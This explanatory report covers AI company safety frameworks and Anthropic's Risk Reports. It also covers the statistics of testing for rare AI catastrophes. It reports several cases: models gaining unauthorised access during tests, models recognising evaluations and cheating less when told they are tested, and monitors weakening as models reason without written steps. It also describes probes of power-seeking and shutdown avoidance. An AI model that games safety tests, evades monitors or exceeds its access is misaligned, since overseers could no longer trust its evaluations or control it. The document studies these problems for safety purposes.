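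These counts are approximate. Zhu used Claude models for much of the coding, and no other person independently checked the results. The models disagreed fairly often about whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part. The study also gives every material change equal weight, so dropping a pause counts the same as relaxing a reporting schedule. It doesn't cover motives, and a weaker rule may sometimes be better. But even the 30% figure means readers can't rely on a company's summary to learn what it has stopped promising.

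Zhu proposes a simple remedy for that part of the problem, which is for companies to list every commitment they change and say whether it became stronger or weaker. California requires a company to justify a material change to its safety framework, and the EU's code asks for an explanation of how and why the framework changed, but neither requires a full list of changes. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of many of its smaller revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0.

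### What the Risk Reports revealed

The new system relies on Anthropic to describe its own risks honestly, and the company has disclosed some embarrassing facts. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an online commentary on the company's second report, says that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz had doubted that the reports would be worth much, but in Don't Worry About the Vase's *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot it could have kept to itself.

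The same report was less frank about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The speedup matters because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards and is one way to cross the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it achieved without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress compounds, so if effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed, as much as in two normal years.

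In the public report, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

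METR therefore concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that the August report had understated the acceleration. It still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by then. They disagreed about how close Anthropic was to a threshold it had set itself, and the company's public wording made it look further away than its private analysis suggested.

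On the same day, METR published a separate assessment based on about eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's finding that, over the previous year, scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure. Even with privileged access, its investigators could not say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed the seemingly precise threshold of two.

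Outsiders are in a much weaker position. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of the finding.

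The terms of such reviews have improved a little. In an October review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For the November work, METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its findings. An earlier review from May was also critical. In it, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's first Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. The reports improve on a general assurance of safety because they give outsiders specific claims to challenge, but so far the challenges have depended on access that Anthropic chose to grant.

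At the beginning of November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's findings showed the company had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish report that cites the *Financial Times*, describes the step as activating part of the policy.

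This gives some support to both sides. Karnofsky had predicted that a company would find it easier to admit reaching a threshold if the admission didn't force it to stop, and Anthropic did admit it, based only on expectation. But the new policy may not deserve much of the credit, because METR had just published its findings and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose bad news. The critics can point out that reaching one of the company's most serious thresholds triggered reviews and security projects instead of an automatic pause.

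### Making a revisable rule bind

A rule written early is likely to be wrong in places. Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated research, sometimes for good reasons. The wording in version 3.0 could have referred either to the speed of AI progress or to the productivity of researchers, which are very different things. If Anthropic had kept that wording, a very important decision would have depended on an ambiguous threshold.

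If a company can revise a safety rule at will, it has the strongest reason to do so when the rule matters most, which is when the company would rather do something else. Anthropic's promise to pause was easy to keep in 2023, when the relevant models were years away. The company abandoned the promise when it expected to need it, before the promise had been seriously tested.

Companies could reduce the conflict by making the procedure for changing a limit harder to change than the limit itself. They could list every change, as Zhu proposes, and have an outside reviewer comment before a weaker rule takes effect. A waiting period would keep a company from loosening a threshold in the same week that a model crossed it. Anthropic could still have corrected its ambiguous wording under such a procedure, but a sudden retreat would have been harder. A company willing to accept the criticism and wait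 could still weaken its limits.

Companies can also make a promise conditional on what their competitors do, as Anthropic has in its appendix. This addresses the worry about falling behind, but no company can easily see how well its competitors protect their models or what those models can do. A condition that requires clear evidence about competitors may therefore never be met, even if every company would be willing to slow down.

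Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. A rule that applied to everyone would remove its main reason for not pausing alone, so Williams and Freund think that, by its own reasoning, the company should campaign harder for regulation. Until such a rule exists, Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

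A law would be harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, but also harder to correct. Thomas therefore sees one advantage in the failure of the 2023 design. Anthropic tried its precise thresholds voluntarily, so it could discover that they worked badly before any government made them compulsory.

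## How much can testing show about rare catastrophes?

People inside and outside the company judge a model's safety largely by its test results. Tests measure common failures well, but a rare catastrophe, such as a coding agent destroying every backup, will probably never happen during testing. Engineers therefore have to work out what a record with no failures implies.

### What a clean record proves

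Let p be the unknown probability that the agent fails on any one job. Suppose the jobs are independent, so that a failure on one doesn't change the probability of a failure on another. The probability that the agent completes n jobs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would make such a record less than 5% likely, and they call the highest remaining value the 95% upper bound. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

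After 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If customers then used the agent a billion times, a failure rate of 0.03% would produce 300,000 failures. The agent might also be perfectly safe, and the test can't show which is true.

Showing that the rate of catastrophes is below one in a billion, as in aviation, would take about 3 billion runs without one. If each run lasted an hour, 10,000 agents working day and night would need 34 years. Ten thousand runs of the same hundred tasks also provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent runs would.

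The bound uses only the test results, and other knowledge can justify a lower estimate. For example, an engineer who has checked that the agent has no connection to the backups has better reason to believe the backups are safe from it than any number of clean runs could provide.

The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of them, the bound rises to 3/(d × n), so missing half the failures doubles it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily failures can go unnoticed. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what its models had done) from hacking tests that might have had internet access, and found the three cases of unauthorised access mentioned earlier. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. It then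 searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and found no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times higher. The rates differ because much of the larger collection came from work in which this kind of incident was probably far less likely. The incidents were also not independent, since all four happened in tests that were built by the same outside partner and connected to the internet by a configuration mistake. How often people make such mistakes matters more for predicting the next incident than how many transcripts Anthropic has.

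### Several safeguards, one fault

Aircraft manufacturers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often several would fail together, rather than flying a plane for billions of hours before selling it. An AI company could do the same with three safeguards on its payment system: a classifier that checks commands, a second model that reviews the agent's plan and a monitor that watches the database. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. The company could check the 1% figures with a few thousand tests, so this method seems to demonstrate a very low risk with relatively little testing.

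Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates understates the risk if a single fault can defeat them all, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose such a fault occurs once in a thousand times, and each of three safeguards also fails 0.9% of the time for its own reasons. Each safeguard still fails about 1% of the time when tested alone, but the chance that all three fail is about 0.001 + 0.009³, or one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million that multiplying would give.

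| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

With the shared fault, the third and fourth safeguards add almost nothing. The company would do better to find the fault, or to replace one safeguard with something that doesn't share it. A shared fault is a concern when the agent, the classifier and the reviewer are all language models trained on similar text, because the same misleading command might fool all of them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

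Testing each safeguard separately can't reveal a shared fault. If the company tested all three together 3,000 times, it would have a 95% chance of seeing a once-in-a-thousand joint failure, provided that the tests included the conditions that trigger it. Showing that joint failures are rarer than one in a million would still take about 3 million joint tests, so testing the safeguards separately doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

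### When the safety argument is wrong

A company might instead argue from a system's design that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an argument gives only the probability of catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, A that the argument is sound and ¬A that it is flawed. Then

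P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A.

Suppose the estimated risk in a safety case is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, which is almost all of the total risk. Even if engineers improved the design enough to lower the estimated risk to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in ten thousand. The only ways to reduce it much would be to make a flaw less likely or less dangerous.

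Assuming a 1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and not every serious error leads to a retraction. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test involved an error of model. Its designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

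The closest example to an AI safety case is the risk calculation for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Physicists calculated that the chance of it creating a form of matter that could destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Two researchers noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion.

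The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower is fair when the original estimate is 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reply wouldn't work for a powerful AI system, because people can describe plausible ways that running it would cause a disaster and leaving it off would not.

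The main difficulty is estimating P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails. The 1% in the example above is a guess. If the right figure were one in a million, the total risk would be almost the same as the safety case's estimate. Ord and his co-authors concede that people have very little idea what value to use. Their formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for producing a better one.

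Several independent arguments can make a safety case stronger. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, gave three arguments against danger from tiny black holes. The second was needed only if the first failed, and the third only if both did. An AI company could argue that its agent can't reach the company's backups, and separately that the agent couldn't destroy them if it did. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. But a team that writes both arguments may make the same mistake in each, which would make that chance higher.

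Anthropic's four incidents are a small example of an argument that failed because its premise was false. The models had internet access by mistake, so the argument that they couldn't break into an outside company over the internet because they had no access didn't hold.

### Losses with fat tails

The discussion so far has treated a failure as something that either happens or doesn't. But failures also differ in size, and for some kinds of loss the largest failures matter more than all the others combined. A distribution of losses has a fat tail if the probability of a loss falls only slowly as its size grows. Damage from wars and pandemics is usually closer to this pattern than human height is, since nobody is ten times taller than average.

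As an invented example, suppose that every AI accident costs at least $1 million, and that the probability of an accident costing more than x million dollars is 1/x². Accidents costing between $1 million and $10 million then contribute $1.8 million to the average cost, and each further tenfold range contributes a tenth as much as the one before. The average is $2 million, and a company could estimate it reasonably well from its past accidents. If the probability is 1/x instead, every tenfold range contributes the same $2.3 million. There are infinitely many ranges, so the average is infinite. The average of a company's past accidents would still be finite, but it would tend to keep rising as the record grew longer.

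In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman used fat tails to prove what he called the "dismal theorem" and applied it to climate change. He asked how much people today should give up for one extra unit of future consumption. The poorer future people turn out to be, the more that unit is worth to them. In the standard formula, its value is C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a multiple of today's and η (eta) measures how strongly people dislike risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people with half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people with a hundredth of it.

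Even if economic growth follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, economists have to estimate its spread from a limited history, and allowing for error in that estimate gives the forecast a fat tail. As consumption approaches zero, the value of an extra unit then rises faster than the probability of such low consumption falls, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. This seems to imply that people today should sacrifice almost everything for a little more security. Weitzman did not recommend this. He avoided the infinity by limiting how bad the worst outcome could be, but the answer then depended heavily on a limit that nobody knew how to set.

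William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of extra consumption has to rise without limit as people approach ruin. If η is 2 and consumption could never fall below a hundredth of today's level, an extra unit would never be worth more than 10,000 times what it is worth today. A one-in-a-million chance of consumption falling that far would add only 1% of today's value to the expected value, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would still work. Nordhaus also argued that extreme outcomes matter less when people can learn about a danger and respond in time.

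Nordhaus is right that infinite expected losses mostly result from the formula. But his second reply is weaker for AI than for a slowly warming climate, because a later response might not work after a loss of control. Weitzman's more modest point, that the expected loss can depend mainly on outcomes missing from the data, also holds. More tests of ordinary accidents would do little to show how likely those outcomes are.

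### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Engineers who design flood defences often have a few decades of river records but need to plan for a flood that comes once in a thousand years. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues use the same theory to forecast rare behaviour in language models.

Jones and colleagues estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, its chance of producing the specified bad behaviour, whereas an ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. If a model complies with a request for dangerous instructions twice in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 0.2%. A test that tried the query once would probably have recorded a refusal. The method therefore gets useful information from queries that haven't yet caused a failure.

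Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, so it indicates roughly how dangerous the worst of n queries will be. The study found that −ln Q(n), which shrinks towards zero as Q(n) approaches 1, tends to fall by a constant factor whenever n increases tenfold. In the invented example below, it halves each time. The company measures the values in the first two rows and extrapolates the rest.

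| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Chance that the worst query succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

In a test of 1,000 queries, even the most effective one would almost always fail. But an attacker who tried 100,000 is forecast to find one that works more than a quarter of the time. The forecast extends a trend fitted to the ten highest success probabilities in the test.

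The researchers tested this method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query's probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all test sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data instead of just the extremes.

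The average error across all these forecasts, however, was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by one power of ten at most, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these larger errors must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in absolute terms was below two percentage points. Such errors hardly matter for a minor harm, but if a single success could cause a catastrophe, a company would need to know whether the probability was one in a million or one in a billion.

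Small probabilities also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the overall risk was high even though no single query was reliably dangerous.

In a second experiment, the researchers looked for misaligned choices by giving one model many different background instructions, such as to act as a medical assistant with a certain personality, and asking it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no instruction in the test had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a company would most want a forecast. A model's answers to such questions also might not match what it would do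 as an agent.

The method relies on the strong assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. An attacker who studies the model and invents a new kind of trick violates this assumption, as does a customer who finds a new use for the agent. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the distribution where the trend holds. The researchers could check their forecasts only up to hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas a popular model answers billions. They think the trend would continue, but nobody has checked at that scale. The method still improves on counting failures, particularly for known kinds of misuse that a company can test in large numbers.

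### Models that change and models that notice

A manufacturer can test one sample of an alloy and learn about the next because both have the same composition. AI companies often replace their models within months, and 10,000 runs of one version without a failure show little about a version with a different failure rate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists both of these possibilities among the limitations of its risk assessment: abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and the company's models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

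A model that recognises a test is a problem because the statistics assume it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that test awareness in Chinese models had risen within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American ones.

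A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic has tried to distinguish the two in Mythos 5.2 with tools that examine the model's internal workings. In the online commentary *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the company's automated audits, the model apparently treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% for an earlier model, Opus 5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

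It isn't obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in a safety test than in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring improved the results substantially if the description was right and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. A model that guesses the wrong purpose can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

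A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found the more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment measured agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating in the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. The result is compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line hinted at the test's purpose. One update was enough to change how the model responded to the line, so findings about a model can quickly become out of date.

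Test recognition can greatly weaken the 3/n bound. Suppose a model recognises a fraction *a* of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, whatever it would do otherwise. Only the other (1 − *a*) × n runs are evidence about how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *a*) × n). If *a* were 43%, 10,000 clean runs would count as 5,700. If *a* were 96%, they would count as 400, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.75%, or 7.5 million failures in a billion uses. These figures are illustrative, because neither published percentage measures *a* directly. The loss of evidence could also be greater than the formula suggests, because scenarios that give a model a chance to cause a catastrophe are probably the hardest to make realistic.

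More realistic tests would help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests for known risks, simulations of real deployment, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people look for bad behaviour. An audit can find a failure that random sampling would miss, but it doesn't show how often that failure would occur in ordinary use.

Monitoring real work avoids much of the problem and provides far more runs than any test. It still depends on d, the fraction of failures that people or monitors notice, and that fraction may be falling. Many monitors depend on a model's written reasoning, and models increasingly need to write less of it. According to the Chinese report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, and it did so without any written working. The best model tested before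 could do this only for problems that would take about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind those findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Real use also can't provide a first example of a catastrophe unless one happens. As a partial solution, Ord and his co-authors suggest checking whether a risk estimate also predicts smaller, more common accidents correctly. If a company's model of the risk implies one lost database a year and the company loses five, it knows that something in its reasoning is wrong before it has lost every backup. If it loses one, as predicted, its estimate for the backups could still be wrong, because they might fail for a different reason.

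## Do present safety frameworks leave catastrophic tail risks unaddressed?

A company can only test for dangers that somebody has thought of. Its safety framework determines which dangers staff look for, so they may never examine the ones it omits. Critics argue that the omitted dangers could include the worst ones, and that no company has estimated how much risk they add.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (April 2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes the most detailed case that present frameworks leave catastrophic tail risks unaddressed. It reviews the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had at the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the essay as the authors' own view.

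### The argument from incomplete lists

The argument has four premises:

1. Companies' frameworks guard against a list of dangers, such as hacking and help with biological weapons.
2. The list is incomplete.
3. The missing dangers may include the worst ones.
4. No company estimates the total risk that remains, including the risk from missing dangers.

If all four are true, a company can't know that its total risk is acceptable, however well it handles the dangers on its list.

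The frameworks' wording supports the claim that they work from lists. Google DeepMind derived its thresholds from "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Meta considered a danger only if its staff could trace how a model would cause a catastrophe and simulate a scenario along that path. Meta wanted its assessments to rest on evidence, but Collman and colleagues point out that failing to find a path to disaster doesn't mean there isn't one. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI did promise to search for unknown categories of catastrophic risk and track them "as they emerge", but the critics reply that the harm may already have happened by then.

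Even for a single kind of harm, it is hard to list every ability that could let a model cause it. Google DeepMind tried to define the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause each kind of harm. But a model might help someone create a dangerous pathogen because it has specialist knowledge of biology, because it can quickly learn any skill, or because it is very good at planning and delegating. A test of biological knowledge would catch only the first of these models.

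Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because it didn't understand the ability well enough. Yet for its more capable models it promised a "compelling case" that it wasn't overlooking any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues call extreme persuasion an obvious counterexample. They also point out that the promise covers overlooked threats only one at a time. If there were 50 such threats, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, none would look substantial on its own, but the chance of at least one causing a catastrophe that year would be about 5%.

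In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Kolt gives reasons to think that the dangers companies overlook may be the worst ones, and not just minor ones. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. Companies also have little incentive to look for harms that would fall mostly on the rest of society. A harm with no precedent and no data is therefore especially likely to be left out, and the largest possible harms from AI have no precedent.

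Kolt was criticising proposed American and European regulations, which then contained little about general-purpose AI. The EU has since added obligations for the most advanced models, but Kolt's reasoning also applies to a company that considers only the scenarios it can simulate.

The incidents of 2026 give limited support to the claim that companies' lists of dangers are incomplete. OpenAI had already listed hacking as a danger before its models broke into Hugging Face, but its staff had missed the route, through undiscovered flaws in outside software. The other incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year also mostly involved familiar dangers, such as unauthorised access, arising in unexpected ways. This is good evidence that companies overlook routes to harm, but much weaker evidence that they overlook whole categories of harm. Past incidents cannot settle whether the worst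 dangers are among those missing.

### What twelve frameworks promise

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, graded twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Tentative wording such as "we may" scored lower than a commitment such as "we will".

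Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, the Emirati company G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Best company | Score with every best practice |
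|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

These percentages don't measure how much of the risk a company has dealt with, since one sound safeguard might remove most of it and earn few points. The individual criteria are more informative, and several bear directly on the critics' argument.

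Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on finding previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that people attacking their models in tests might find new dangers, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process for finding new categories of danger. Meta did better on a related criterion. It said it might add entirely new areas of risk to its assessments, and promised to design tests for any new scenarios its experts identified.

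As earlier reviews had found, no company stated a full risk tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no acceptable probability for it. No company showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within a stated limit. This strongly supports the claim that the frameworks contain no estimate of total risk.

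Companies also scored poorly on loss of control, a danger they do list. The median score for their measures against it was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they already had. Identifying more dangers would therefore not be enough, because a company can list a catastrophe and still have no good way to prevent it.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, so a company with careful staff and a short document would score badly, while one that broke its promises could score well. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed to sharing its test results. The researchers also gave credit for promising a practice without judging its quality, so a capability threshold could earn points even if the company had set it too high to be useful.

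The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which assessed more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI took its criteria from the method of Campos and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, and it had helped G42 with the framework that ranked third. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so readers can check its judgements. These limits cast little doubt on the zeros, because it is fairly easy to see whether a document mentions a search for unknown risks.

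### Are the gaps just growing pains?

A framework's first version is bound to have gaps, and its defenders can reasonably say that companies will fill them. Early voluntary frameworks may also make it easier to pass good laws later. The EU and California have since written frameworks into their rules, which is some evidence for this.

At least four of the five frameworks that Collman and colleagues criticised have changed, with mixed results. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks, but it also made several thresholds vaguer and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors. OpenAI's framework became weaker on unknown risks. The 2023 version described its categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a dedicated workstream to find new ones, but the version that SaferAI graded no longer included that workstream.

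xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025. The draft had promised that outside specialists would test the company's safeguards, but the final version says only that xAI may show them unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the ones for hacking.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to what the critics wanted, but they rate the overall danger in words, not numbers.

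Safety frameworks can therefore improve, but they won't necessarily, and California's fines of up to $1 million per violation for companies that break their own frameworks may even discourage firm commitments. Waiting also makes problems harder to fix, which Kolt explains with a dilemma described by David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, changing course is easy, but the need to do so is hard to see. By the time the harm is obvious, society depends on the technology and changing course is expensive.

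### Putting a number on the unknown

Collman and colleagues want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it creates, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it will accept. For dangers nobody has anticipated, they would settle for a single rough estimate, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe. They argue that even a guess to the nearest power of ten would help, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% chance. Words are easier to misunderstand than numbers, since one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 10% and another may take it to mean 0.1%.

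However, an invented probability can mislead, because it may look as solid as the measured figures printed next to it. A company that wants to go ahead can also simply pick a low one. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that probabilities lose much of their meaning when nobody can say which events they refer to. Collman and colleagues expect people to attack the companies' numbers and say this is largely the purpose of stating them, because outsiders can't challenge an assumption that a company never states.

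Suppose a company will accept a 1% annual risk of catastrophe and estimates the risk from listed dangers at 0.3%. An optimist on its staff puts the risk from all other dangers at 0.1%, and a pessimist puts it at 10%, so the total is either 0.4% or 10.3%. Further work on the listed dangers couldn't settle whether the company is within its limit. The two guesses don't settle it either, but they show that the answer depends almost entirely on dangers nobody has examined. Without the guesses, the company would report 0.3% and appear to be well within its limit.

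Companies could give such guesses some basis by counting the incidents they did not expect. The petroleum industry distinguishes risks that a company has formally documented from those it did not expect, and investigators of accidents and near misses try to move risks from the second group to the first. An AI company could record whether it had listed each incident's cause beforehand. If 10 of its last 40 incidents had unlisted causes, perhaps a quarter of the next few will too, provided that its models and their uses stay similar. Such a company could not justifiably claim that its list is nearly complete. The count would be little help, however, in predicting how severe the next unexpected incident might be.

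### Protection that doesn't depend on the list

Containment can work against dangers that nobody has foreseen, because a network block or a central halt system doesn't depend on knowing what an agent is trying to do. Such general safeguards are also among the better-specified parts of the frameworks. In SaferAI's study, the highest score for information security was 74%, for Amazon, while the highest score for safeguards against misuse was 40%.

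Engineers have long used general margins of safety in this way. They built pressure vessels with thicker walls and bridges with extra supports before they could calculate loads precisely. This protected people from many errors, but Collman and colleagues note that such designs could still fail in ways the engineers hadn't imagined. For example, wind can make a bridge deck oscillate until it breaks, and extra strength against heavy traffic may not prevent that. Similarly, blocking an agent's network access doesn't stop it from harming people through its advice.

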